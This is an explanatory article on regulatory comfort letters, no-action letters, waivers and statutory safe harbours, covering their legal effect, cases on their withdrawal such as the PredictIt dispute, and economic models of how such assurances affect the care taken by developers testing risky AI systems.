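# Regulatory comfort letters and moral hazard in the supervised testing of risky AI

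## What is a regulatory comfort letter, and how does a company get one?

A regulatory comfort letter is an informal written assurance from a regulator that it does not intend to act against an activity described to it. US financial regulators have issued such letters for decades, and governments now offer related assurances to companies that test or deploy risky AI. Critics fear that these assurances weaken accountability and encourage companies to take more risk. Supporters reply that they let regulators observe experiments that would otherwise run unsupervised.

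Accountability here means the practical chance that a company must explain, pay for or stop conduct that causes harm. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a shopkeeper with full fire insurance has less reason to buy sprinklers. The worry with comfort letters is that a company that no longer expects a fine will expose its customers or the public to more danger. Supervised testing means trying out a product or an AI model while a public body observes, sets conditions or receives reports.

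### Letters, waivers, safe harbours and sandboxes

In a comfort letter, a regulator states how it intends to use its enforcement discretion, which is its freedom to choose which violations to pursue. The letter does not change the law. The most common US form is the no-action letter, in which an agency or its staff state that, on the facts given, they will not bring or recommend an enforcement case. In November 2025, for example, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote to Fuse Crypto Limited that they would not recommend enforcement if it sold its digital tokens in the way its lawyer had described, without registering them (SEC, 2025).

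The European Commission used to issue what it called "comfort letters" in competition cases. Under a system dating from 1962, companies notified it of agreements that might restrict competition, and its officials closed many of the files with an informal letter saying they saw no reason to act. Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification from 1 May 2004, which also ended the use of these letters.

A waiver formally exempts a named party from a rule for a limited time, usually with conditions. In May 2026 the SEC temporarily registered Paxos Securities Settlement Company as a clearing agency, a firm that settles trades between buyers and sellers, and exempted it from two statutory requirements for up to 18 months. An exemptive order is a form of waiver that can also cover a class of firms. In September 2026 the SEC gave certain venues that trade blockchain versions of listed shares a five-year,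 conditional exemption from the legal definition of an exchange.

A statutory safe harbour is a provision passed by the legislature that shields a party from liability if it relied in good faith on an official approval. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, for example, a lender that follows an approval from an authorised official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is not liable for doing so, even if a court later rejects the approval.

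A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some legal relief. In the sandbox that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016, firms try new financial products on small numbers of real customers. A company in a sandbox may hold a no-action letter, a waiver or neither.

These distinctions matter to injured customers because many statutes give them a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for the regulator. In a no-action letter, officials describe their own enforcement plans. Whether the letter binds anyone else is a separate question.

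### An SEC request, step by step

The SEC's process is the easiest to follow, since the agency publishes its procedure and the letters. Most requests about selling securities go to the Division of Corporation Finance, the SEC's office for company disclosure. A company may begin with a phone call. The division answered 32,500 informal inquiries in fiscal year 2005, according to *Full Disclosure Interpretive Guidance* (2007), an audit by the SEC's inspector general. Staff require a written request when the answer depends on the specific facts.

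The SEC's *Corporation Finance Submission Form for No-Action, Interpretive and Exemptive Letters* lists what a request should contain. Writers must cite the exact subsection of the statute, name the company and everyone else involved, and give all the facts that staff need to reach a conclusion. The Division of Corporation Finance will not answer letters about unnamed companies or hypothetical situations, and it asks writers not to cover every case that might arise later. The writer, usually the company's lawyer, also explains why there might be a legal problem, offers an opinion on the answer, and gives the basis for that opinion. The division encourages writers to enclose their legal research. Staff therefore start from the company's account of the facts and its reading of the law.

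Staff next send comments and questions. The 2007 auditors found that the division's chief counsel aimed to send first comments within thirty days and did so about half the time. They attributed the delays to novel requests and seasonal workload. The office answered 235 requests in fiscal 2005, excluding those about shareholder proposals, and the auditors estimated that at least a fifth were second attempts after a first request had failed. Staff generally refer a question to the commissioners when it is of substantial importance and is either novel or highly complex.

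Staff decline to give a view on some subjects. The SEC's *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (1980) lists ten, including hypothetical questions and the sale of gems and rare books as investments. The division explained that it often could not verify the facts, and that readers might misapply its answer to somewhat different facts. The Commission had told staff not to comment on time-shares and other novel property schemes, because outsiders could draw wrong inferences from staff views in an area that was still evolving. Staff are now less cautious about new products, and since September 2025 they have answered a series of letters about individual crypto tokens.

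If staff do take a position, they write either that they will not recommend enforcement or that they cannot give that assurance. Since 1980 they have attached a short answer to the incoming letter and sent both back, without restating the facts. The reply of 3 November 2026 about Canton Coin, a crypto token, shows how much such an answer depends on the request. Staff noted the company's representations that the coin draws its value from the running of its network and from supply and demand, with no reliance on managers' efforts, and that the network has no central party. On the facts presented, they would not recommend enforcement if the coin was issued as the lawyer described.

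Staff also don't have to agree with a company's argument to give the assurance. In December 2025 they granted relief to the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities centrally for the US market, "without necessarily concurring" with its analysis. Under section 202.1(d) of the SEC's rules (SEC, 2003), staff opinions are not an official expression of the Commission's views. Courts have often deferred to them anyway. In *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, Nagy (1998) criticised this deference as unwarranted.

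The last step is publication. *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, section 200.81 of the SEC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires staff to open a no-action request and their reply to public inspection as soon as practicable after replying. A company can ask for confidentiality, but for no more than 120 days after the reply. If staff refuse, the company has 30 days to withdraw its request for a letter. If it does, staff send no reply and the request stays unpublished in the Commission's files.

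### How many letters, and about what

The SEC adopted that publication policy in October 1970. Before then, lawyers could study past letters only through private exchanges among specialists. *SEC No-Action Letters*, by the law professor William Lockhart, draws on his investigation for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Staff told him that in 1968 the Division of Corporation Finance was writing about 5,000 no-action letters a year, some 80 per cent of the output of the whole SEC staff. About four fifths of the letters from the division's chief counsel's office dealt with whether a person who had received unregistered stock could sell it.

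The problem was hard because the law depended on the buyer's intent. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register stock before selling it to the public, which requires disclosing information about itself. Ordinary owners may resell without registration, but "underwriters" may not, and the Act's definition includes anyone who bought from the company "with a view to" distributing the stock. Lockhart gave the example of a director who receives shares privately, holds them for six months and then wants to sell through a broker. Staff would ordinarily treat the sale as evidence that he had meant to resell from the start and refuse him a letter, even if he had signed a statement that he was buying to invest. A holder who had since suffered a severe and unforeseeable financial setback had a better chance, because the setback explained why he had changed his mind.

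In January 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 144, which replaced much of this guesswork with objective conditions. From 15 April that year, a holder who met them could sell without counting as an underwriter. Lawyers call this a safe harbour too, though it protects any seller who satisfies the rule, without individual approval. Staff announced that they would stop writing no-action letters on resales of stock acquired after the rule took effect. Demand for letters shrank, though Lockhart had doubted it would, since the rule might make more sellers aware that their transactions were doubtful. By 1980 the division was issuing somewhat more than a thousand letters a year, including interpretive letters, in which staff explain a provision without promising anything about enforcement.

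For fiscal 2005, the SEC reported that its Division of Corporation Finance had answered 1,310 formal requests, 450 of them about shareholder proposals, though auditors could not reconcile the other 860 with the division's management reports. The division now issues far fewer letters on matters other than shareholder proposals. The SEC's public list of these letters, *Division of Corporation Finance No-Action, Interpretive and Exemptive Letters*, includes at least 18 dated between January and 24 November 2026, on subjects ranging from crypto tokens to the financing of data centres.

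### Why companies ask and regulators answer

Lockhart found the old demand for these letters puzzling. A securities holder who sold without asking would probably have escaped the SEC's notice. Staff turned down about 40 per cent of requests in a sample of 351 replies from 1969, and a seller could miss a good price while waiting. Nobody had surveyed the applicants, so he offered his explanation as part inquiry and part hypothesis.

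A broker who handled an illegal sale risked censure, suspension or the loss of registration, and between fiscal 1966 and 1969 the SEC brought proceedings against 489 individuals in the trade. The SEC had warned dealers in 1962 that they could not simply rely on the opinion of the seller's lawyer. Investigators who looked into a large, questionable sale were likely to ask why the file held no letter. Many brokers therefore refused to sell until the customer produced either a no-action letter or an opinion from a lawyer they trusted.

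A company with a new product can face the same pressure. Unclear law is reason enough to ask for a letter, but the stronger push will often come from a business partner. An investor about to fund a start-up is in roughly the same position as the broker, as is a licensed bank through which the start-up plans to offer loans. Both stand to lose if the regulator later objects, so either can make a letter a condition of the deal. The letter is then worth money to the company whatever its legal weight, and a regulator's refusal to issue one can end a project that no regulator has forbidden.

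A letter takes a regulator less work than a new rule, because staff can settle one question without public notice and comment. Once the letter is public, other companies and their lawyers can read it. A government task force praised the practice in 1955 as excellent administrative procedure. The regulator also learns from the requests, in which companies identify themselves and describe in detail planned transactions that it might never have noticed. When staff receive many requests on one point, they can turn their answers into general guidance.

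How much explanation a regulator owes in return has been disputed since at least 1970, when the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that staff publish the facts and reasons behind their advice. A dissent published with the recommendation predicted that this would destroy the letters because staff would no longer dare to give quick, informal help, and the people who needed it would go without. The SEC followed the recommendation only in part. It made the letters public, and the practice survived, but staff replies became shorter and usually contain little reasoning.

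Staff can also stop answering requests for comfort letters. Shareholders of US companies may put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, and for decades a company that wanted to leave one out could first ask SEC staff for a no-action letter. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) describes how the division cut back. For the annual meeting season that began in October 2025, it took almost no position on the merits, but it would send a letter of no objection to any company that declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. On 14 August 2026 it ended those letters too, to free staff to review companies' filings. It could do this without a change in the law because no statute or regulation had ever required the staff to reply.

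## Whom does the assurance bind, and can it be taken back?

In US financial regulation, a no-action letter commits only the agency staff who issue it, who could otherwise recommend a case against a company that breaks a rule. It doesn't bind the heads of the agency, who can bring a case, or the other federal agencies, state attorneys general and injured customers who may have claims of their own.

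### Who can still sue

The staff's own commitment is fairly dependable. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, who found that SEC letters are weakly reliable in law but strongly reliable in practice. A recipient can treat a letter as a promise that the division will not bring that transaction to the Commission's attention. But when Lockhart studied the letters around 1970, enforcement staff still felt free to investigate a sale until they had established that it matched the seller's account.

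The commissioners who head the SEC remain free to sue. They warned in 1970 that staff replies did not bind them, and in 1997 they reserved the right to act against staff advice. They seem hardly ever to do so. Lockhart reported that the Commission treated the assurance as binding, although no court had settled whether a company could hold the Commission to a letter. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting from a federal appeals court's ruling in *National Center for Public Policy Research v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (5th Cir. 2024), wrote that the SEC had pointed to no case in which the Commission had overridden a letter and brought an enforcement action.

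One agency's letter does not bind another. Under the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, a letter binds only the division that issued it, not the Commission or its other staff, so it can hardly bind the Justice Department. A letter may still matter as evidence. Lockhart cites a 1960s criminal prosecution of a defendant who had disregarded a staff letter refusing an assurance. An SEC attorney thought this might have helped to show that the violation was wilful. A company with a favourable letter could presumably use it to show that it believed its conduct was lawful.

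States enforce their own laws, and Congress has also let them enforce some federal ones, including the Consumer Financial Protection Act. In its January 2025 sandbox policy, the CFPB (2025) wrote that its approvals "cannot bind, and never could bind" states or private plaintiffs, even when a state sues under that Act. It hoped to sign agreements with state authorities so that a company could seek assurances from the CFPB and the states in one process.

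The leading case on private plaintiffs arose from a shareholder proposal at Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain. In 1991 the company announced that it would not employ people who failed to show "normal heterosexual values", and it fired several gay employees. New York City's pension fund for public employees, which owned shares in the company, asked for a shareholder vote on a policy against such discrimination. Cracker Barrel asked SEC staff for a no-action letter so that it could leave the proposal off the ballot as a matter of "ordinary business". Staff agreed in October 1992 and announced that they would treat proposals about general employment policy as ordinary business even when the proposals raised a social issue. This reversed a position the SEC had adopted in 1976 after public consultation.

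The fund and two other investors sued the SEC, arguing that it could not change a rule by letter without consulting the public again. A district judge agreed, but in *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. SEC* (1995), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It held that the letter had changed no one's legal position, since both the SEC and the investors could still sue Cracker Barrel. A court might then find a violation despite the letter, as a New York court had done in 1986 when it granted shareholders a preliminary injunction.

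The ruling preserves the injured party's claim but makes it harder to challenge the assurance itself. The investors had to sue Cracker Barrel, and then any other company that relied on the new staff position, one at a time. They had warned that the SEC could rewrite its rules by letter and avoid consultation. The judges replied that the agency would gain little from this, because courts examine informal statements more closely than formal rules.

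### How a letter weakens suits that it does not bar

That reply depends on judges examining the question themselves. The Second Circuit believed they did, writing that even when district courts had sided with a no-action letter, they had almost always done their own analysis. Three years later, however, Nagy found that many courts accepted the interpretations in letters as definitive without analysing the provision in dispute.

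The two accounts partly concern different cases. The Second Circuit cited a handful of decisions about shareholder proposals, while Nagy wrote about the securities statutes and rules in general. One of the Second Circuit's examples also supports her argument. In 1981 a New York judge remarked that a plaintiff with no contrary authority to cite would be "hard pressed" to overcome the SEC staff's position. The judge did not treat the letter as binding, but the plaintiff still had to rebut it.

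Courts have less reason to defer today. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but only under conditions the Court set in 2019, which Lee (2025) lists in *An Inch or a Mile*. For example, the regulation must be truly ambiguous, and the reading must reflect the agency's "fair and considered" judgement. A short staff reply that gives few reasons and does not speak for the Commission is unlikely to meet these conditions. Nagy's finding therefore describes the courts of the 1990s better than those of 2026, although a judge may still find a letter persuasive.

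A letter can also deter private lawsuits. Lockhart wrote that an assurance "may also tend to discourage private lawsuits" over sales of unregistered stock, though he gave no figures, and suits that are never filed are hard to count. Buyers in his example had a strong claim, because the Securities Act made the seller liable to them without proof of intent or carelessness, and a staff letter gave the seller no defence. Even so, a lawyer deciding whether to take the case would expect the seller to show the judge that SEC staff had seen the plan and raised no objection. The buyers would also lack the evidence that a public enforcement case tends to uncover. Both obstacles matter most when each customer has lost only a little, because few people will pay for a lawsuit over a small sum.

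### Three statutes that do remove liability

Congress has gone further in three consumer finance laws: the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit; the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in lending; and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and other electronic payments. All three contain the same safe harbour for companies that follow an official approval in good faith, and the protection survives even if the agency later rescinds the approval.

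No-action letters and approvals have very different effects on customers. Suppose a lender tests a new way of presenting loan costs and a borrower sues, arguing that the disclosure violates the Truth in Lending Act. If the lender holds a no-action letter, the court decides whether the disclosure was lawful, and the borrower can win. If the lender holds an approval, the borrower can prove that the disclosure was unlawful and still recover nothing under that Act.

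The CFPB's January 2025 policy offered approvals of this kind. Each would state that the product complied with the relevant law, and the recipient would have a safe harbour "to the fullest extent permitted" by the three statutes. That safe harbour is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's statement in the same document that an approval cannot bind private plaintiffs, because the Truth in Lending provision removes liability to private plaintiffs.

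The most likely reading that reconciles the CFPB's warning with the statute is that an approval does not stop anyone from suing, but the statute gives the company a defence if it can show that it acted in good faith and kept to the approved terms. The warning would then apply in full to claims outside the three Acts, such as those under state consumer law. If the agency meant more than that, it was probably wrong, because a policy statement cannot remove a defence that Congress enacted.

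The policy's terms on past conduct raise a similar doubt. The CFPB promised not to act retroactively after ending an approval unless the company's failure to comply in good faith had harmed consumers or the CFPB had broken the law in granting the approval. A company that breached the approval's terms would fall outside the statutory protection anyway, but one that kept to them could argue that the statutes protect it even if the approval turns out to be invalid. The CFPB withdrew the policy later in 2025, so a court is unlikely to settle the point soon.

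While a waiver lasts, the conduct it covers does not violate the waived rule, so neither a regulator nor a customer can sue under that rule. Other rules, including those against fraud, normally stay in force. The table compares the three instruments.

| | Issuing staff | The agency itself | Other federal agencies | States | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No-action letter** | Promise not to recommend a case, on the facts given | Free to sue, but rarely does | Not bound | Not bound | Free to sue; a judge may find the letter persuasive |
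| **Waiver** | Nothing to enforce under the waived rule if the company meets the conditions | Bound until the waiver ends or the agency changes it | No case under the waived rule; their own laws still apply | State law usually still applies | No claim under the waived rule; other claims survive |
| **Statutory safe harbour** | No liability under that statute for good-faith conduct within the approval | The same; can end the approval for the future | The same defence under that statute only | Probably the same defence under that statute; state law still applies | Can sue, but the company has a complete defence under that statute |

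### Taking a letter back

For most of the history of comfort letters, staff could withdraw them about as easily as they wrote them. Investment advisers, who manage other people's money, often vote their clients' shares at company meetings, and an adviser that also does business with the company has a conflict of interest. In 2004 SEC staff told two firms that sell voting recommendations, Egan-Jones and Institutional Shareholder Services, that advice from an independent third party could address the conflict. Staff said it could "cleanse" the adviser's vote, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *In Advance of Roundtable, SEC Withdraws Letters on Investment Advisers' Reliance* (2018). Although addressed to two firms, the letters mattered to every adviser that bought such recommendations.

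On 13 September 2018 staff withdrew both letters with immediate effect. They said this would "facilitate the discussion" at a public roundtable they were preparing on shareholder voting, and did not accuse either firm of breaking any terms. A commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance Called Into Question*, objected that the discussion could have gone ahead with the letters in place. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *SEC Withdraws Two No-Action Letters Regarding Use of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2018), expected no practical effect for the time being, because a staff bulletin that repeated most of the assurances remained in force. Little changed in practice, but staff had ended a fourteen-year-old assurance in a day, for a reason that had little to do with the conduct it covered.

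The CFTC tried something similar in 2022 and was sued. In 2014 one of its divisions had written a no-action letter for PredictIt, a website where people trade on the outcome of elections and other political events. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, ran the site as a small, non-profit source of research data, with limits of $850 per trader in each contract and 5,000 traders per contract. The division had reserved the right to end the relief at its discretion. In August 2022 it withdrew the letter, saying only that the university had broken the terms, and told the university to close all contracts by 15 February 2023.

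Traders, academics and the companies that serviced the market sued, though the university did not, and they won a preliminary injunction in the Fifth Circuit's *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), by two votes to one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make decisions, courts can review only "final agency action". The majority found that the letter was a form of permission and therefore a licence, so withdrawing it was agency action. The action was final because nobody could appeal the division's decision within the agency, and because it had legal consequences. The judges based the second reason on the CFTC's own rules, under which the recipient "may rely" on a letter. In the majority's view, the agency had therefore given up some of its freedom to enforce.

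The court decided that it could review the withdrawal and found that the withdrawal was probably unlawful. The division had not identified the terms that the university had broken, explained why contracts could not run to their end, or considered the people who had relied on the letter for eight years. In March 2023, after the judges had heard argument, the division sent a fuller explanation, in which it mainly objected that a for-profit company was running the market. The judges refused to accept reasons supplied after the withdrawal. They added that the agency should have given the university a chance to correct the problem, as the Act generally requires before an agency revokes a licence.

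Judge James Ho joined the majority but acknowledged that he knew of no appeals court that had treated a no-action letter, or its withdrawal, as final agency action. The dissenting judge, James Graves, thought the letter was only staff advice, which the commissioners could accept or ignore. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* develops this objection. Courts normally let agencies decide whom to pursue, partly because agencies know how best to use their limited staff. On this view, a no-action letter is like a prosecutor's internal note recommending no charges, and it confers no right that withdrawal could take away.

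Lee defends the decision from the company's side. A company that ignores informal guidance invites enforcement, and one that follows it may find that the agency has changed its mind and considers itself free to do so. Lee expected the ruling to apply to every federal agency in the Fifth Circuit's territory and to persuade courts elsewhere. The note is right about what the letter promised in law, but Lee is right about how people use such letters. They use them that way in large part because the commissioners usually honour them.

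In 2024 a different panel of the Fifth Circuit declined to extend the argument to the SEC. A conservative think tank that owned shares in the supermarket chain Kroger had proposed a report on the risks of leaving "viewpoint" and "ideology" out of the company's equal opportunity policy. SEC staff wrote to Kroger that it had some basis for excluding the proposal. Kroger put the proposal to a vote anyway, and it won less than two per cent. The court dismissed the think tank's challenge to the letter as moot and, in the alternative, for lack of jurisdiction. The statute that governs appeals from the SEC covers only "orders" of the Commission, and the SEC's rules contain no equivalent of the CFTC's "may rely". The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels. Judge Jones thought it contradicted *Clarke*, because companies treat SEC letters as a safe harbour in practice.

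The two rulings favour the holder of a letter over the people the holder might harm. The *Clarke* majority distinguished its case from earlier ones in which outsiders had objected to the granting of a letter, and suggested that such challenges might still fail. So PredictIt's traders could sue to keep an assurance in force, but a customer who thinks staff should never have given one can usually sue only the company.

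### When new harm appears

The PredictIt dispute ended in July 2025, almost three years after the withdrawal. CFTC staff had reserved the right to end the assurance at will. According to a press release from PredictIt (2025), however, the district court entered a final judgment that declared the CFTC's attempts to close the market invalid and barred it from trying again on the basis of the market's current structure and features. The judgment was part of a negotiated resolution with an agency whose new leadership supported the market, so it is weak evidence of what a court would have ordered over the CFTC's opposition. The CFTC also amended the letter to let another organisation run the market, and FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market* reports that the amendment removed the limit of 5,000 traders per contract.

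A regulator with evidence that customers were being hurt would be in a much stronger position than the CFTC was. Before granting a preliminary injunction, a court weighs the harm on each side and the public interest. The CFTC's main argument at that stage was that lawsuits over informal letters would discourage agencies from writing them, which the Fifth Circuit did not find persuasive. Evidence of injured customers would carry far more weight. The Administrative Procedure Act also lets an agency revoke a licence without first offering a chance to comply if the holder acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The *Clarke* majority asked only that the agency give reasons, consider milder alternatives and take some account of those who had relied on the letter. An agency that has been collecting data on a product can do all of this quickly.

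The decision to withdraw a letter is harder when staff suspect a danger they cannot yet demonstrate, as is common when a new and risky product is being tested. If they withdraw the letter early, they will have little evidence to justify it, and a court may keep the product running while the case continues, as it did with PredictIt from January 2023. If they wait for firm evidence, customers bear the risk in the meantime. Lawsuits of this kind may also become more common. In *Suing the SEC*, Rose (2026) argues that the incentives to sue the agency have shifted in recent years, which helps explain why market participants used to sue it so rarely. Outside the Fifth Circuit, however, the older view that courts cannot review these letters still prevails, so for now the problem is mostly confined to that circuit.

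Agencies can adapt in several ways. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* points out that a fresh decision by the full CFTC, rather than its staff, would presumably not count as an after-the-fact excuse. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* (2023) expected agencies to add more reasoning and internal review to their letters, and companies to wait longer for them. An agency could also copy the SEC and avoid stating that anyone may rely on a letter, but the letter would then be worth less to the companies that request it.

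The CFPB's 2025 policy was more promising because it set out the grounds for withdrawal in advance. Recipients could "reasonably rely" on an approval, which is close to the wording that mattered in *Clarke*. But the CFPB could end the approval if the product did not perform as the company had predicted, including if unforeseen risks to consumers appeared. The agency would give written reasons and could allow six months to wind the product down, unless the delay would prolong an injury. A company that accepts such terms will find it hard to argue later that it relied on keeping the approval after harm had appeared.

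The approvals would also have expired after two years. An agency that lets an assurance lapse has less to justify than one that revokes it, and the company has to make the case for an extension. But an assurance could outlast its expiry date if a court regards it as a licence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides on the application.

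## Why might an assurance lead a developer to take more risk?

A developer testing a risky product has to decide how much to spend on preventing harm. After an accident, it may face a penalty from the regulator and claims from the people injured. A simple economic model of how companies respond when an assurance reduces these costs explains most of the worry about comfort letters.

### The model and an example

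Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, used the model to compare lawsuits with safety rules. A company spends an amount x on care, which means any precaution that makes harm less likely. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. To add a regulator to the model, let E be the penalty that the company expects from the regulator if harm occurs, and L the private claims it expects to pay. A company that considers only its own costs picks the x that minimises

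x + p(x)(E + L).

The first term is the cost of care and the second is the expected cost of an accident. A comfort letter lowers E, and a statutory safe harbour can lower L as well. Either way, each dollar spent on care saves the company less.

Suppose a company is about to test an AI financial adviser on real customers. If the company takes no care, the test has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Basic care costs $0.2 million and cuts the chance to 4 per cent, while full care costs $0.5 million and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. If harm occurs, the company expects to pay $6 million to the regulator and $6 million to customers. The table gives its expected total cost in millions of dollars.

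| | No care | Basic care | Full care | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty and private claims both in force** | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Full care |
| **A letter removes the penalty** | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Basic care |
| **A safe harbour removes the claims as well** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No care |

Once the company has a letter, moving from basic to full care still costs $0.3 million but saves only $0.18 million in expected claims, so the company stops at basic care. Harm becomes four times as likely. If the company also has a safe harbour, care saves it nothing, so it takes no care.

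A letter does not always change how much care a company takes. With these figures, the company takes full care if it expects an accident to cost it more than $10 million, and no care if it expects a cost below about $3.3 million. A company facing private claims of $11 million would take full care with or without a letter. Losing business deters carelessness as a penalty does, but a regulator cannot waive it. If an accident would also drive away customers worth $5 million, the company in the example would take full care despite the letter.

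Taking more risk is sometimes better for society. If an accident does $6 million of total harm and customers recover all of it, basic care is better for everyone, because full care would cost $0.3 million more and prevent only $0.18 million of expected harm. The letter is harmful when an accident costs other people much more than the company will have to pay them.

### Why private claims often fall short

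Shavell gives two reasons why companies often pay too little. Victims may not sue, for example because they cannot trace the harm to its source, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. In his formula, the company expects to pay q × min{h, y} after an accident, where h is the harm, q is the chance of a lawsuit and y is the company's assets. The $6 million of private claims in the example would fit an accident that does $12 million of harm and has a 50% chance of leading to a lawsuit.

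A comfort letter weakens incentives more for a company that can pay both the fine and the claims than for one with few assets. A start-up with $3 million can't lose more than that, so in the example it takes no care with or without a letter. The letter changes little because a fine the start-up could never pay wasn't restraining it.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring AI developers, moral hazard is typically greater when a policy covers harm to others than when it covers harm to the policyholder. A shopkeeper with full fire insurance still does not want to be burned, but a developer lacks that motive for care when its customers bear the losses.

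A regulator can avoid both of Shavell's problems by setting a standard of care in advance, which a company must meet whether or not anyone would sue it. But because the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, it sets the same standard for all, which is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell found that the best policy usually combines regulation with liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would if there were no lawsuits, and the fear of claims pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies were certain to pay for all the harm they cause, claims would be enough on their own. If lawsuits are very rare or companies very poor, claims add nothing to the standard. A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), also includes administrative costs among the factors that should decide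 the choice between the two methods.

Supervised testing could make regulation and private claims work better together. A regulator that examines one company's plan learns something about how dangerous that company is and can set conditions to match. Private claims then protect against whatever the company left out of its account. A no-action letter with conditions keeps both protections, while a safe harbour removes the private claims.

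Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, asked when it is worthwhile to give up claims against a company. In their model, a company pays for experiments, decides whether to launch, and may later withdraw the product. The answer depends on how much of the benefit of a good product goes to people other than the company. If the company keeps nearly all of it, claims should stay in force, because a company shielded from them collects the gains from a good product, escapes the losses from a bad one, and so persists with poor prospects that it ought to drop. If a good product would greatly benefit others, as a vaccine does in a pandemic, the company experiments too little and a shield is justified. On this reasoning, a company testing an AI system that searches for new medicines has a stronger case for a safe harbour than the developer of a trading tool that earns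 most of what the tool is worth.

### Developers who underestimate the danger

Suppose that, instead of knowing the true odds, the company believes every risk is half as large as it really is. With the penalty and the claims both in force, it expects total costs of $0.60 million for no care, $0.44 million for basic care and $0.56 million for full care. A well-informed company with a letter expects the same costs, and both companies choose basic care. If the company that underestimates the risks also gets a letter, its expected costs fall to $0.30 million, $0.32 million and $0.53 million, and it takes no care.

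In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited group of users. The larger the group, the better the chance of learning how much harm the system does. In a second period, the developer either releases the system widely or withdraws it. Without regulation, the developer tends to test on too many people and to release some systems that do more harm than good, because it bears only a small part of the harm and is more optimistic than the rest of society.

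If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, the regulator could solve the problem by charging the developer for all the harm that occurs. An optimistic developer, however, expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax based on expected harm could correct for the optimism, but the regulator would have to know what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that, in their model, the regulator doesn't need this knowledge. It can cap the number of people in the test, then use the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This works even if the developer could not pay for the harm.

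In an earlier paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the same three economists, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, found that neither regulatory approval nor liability was enough alone, but that cheap mandatory testing combined with liability worked. The 2026 result does not show that sandboxes can free companies from claims where care matters, because the developer in that model decides only how many people to serve and at what price, not how carefully to build the system or run the test. A cap on users gives a company no reason to spend money on care. The model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is too fearful would set the cap too low.

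A cap on the number of test users limits the damage a careless company can do. Suppose the company in the example tests its adviser on a tenth of its customers, and an accident does a tenth of the harm, or $1.2 million instead of $12 million. With no care, the expected harm is $0.12 million, the same as from a full launch with full care. A regulator can therefore tolerate more moral hazard in a small test if the harm grows with the number of users.

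With some AI systems, a single failure could injure many people who never used the product. Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, consider risks so large that full liability is impractical. They find that liability can't bring about the best level of research into reducing these risks, and that rules limiting the risks directly can do better. A comfort letter that suspends such rules would remove the more useful protection.

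Testing also has to be reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that if a release can't be undone, the regulator should decide at the outset and allow the system only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, reach a related result about official approvals. If an activity costs little to stop, a regulator may be right to allow it despite expecting a net loss, because the regulator can learn from the activity and end it if the results are bad. This argument weakens as the cost of stopping rises.

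In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how fast a test should grow. Companies learn about a technology both by expanding its use, which may cause irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. They show that a cap on the rate of expansion, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee however the company learns. According to their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a regulator should change a sandbox's limits only when its own beliefs about the danger change. Where harms are rare and extreme, a period without a disaster makes everyone more optimistic, and a company whose product has run smoothly will probably be the first to ask for more users.

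### How an assurance can make a developer more careful

Supporters of comfort letters argue that without them, vague law makes companies too cautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this can happen but need not. In their example, a railway's engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields, and nobody knows how much risk a court will accept. Extra care reduces the damages the railway will pay if it loses in court, but because it may win anyway, it expects to save less than the harm it prevents. This alone would lead it to take too little care. Extra care also makes the railway less likely to lose and have to pay anything, which can lead it to take too much care, especially if a slight breach makes it liable for the whole loss. If a court charges it only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, the pressure towards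 excessive care disappears.

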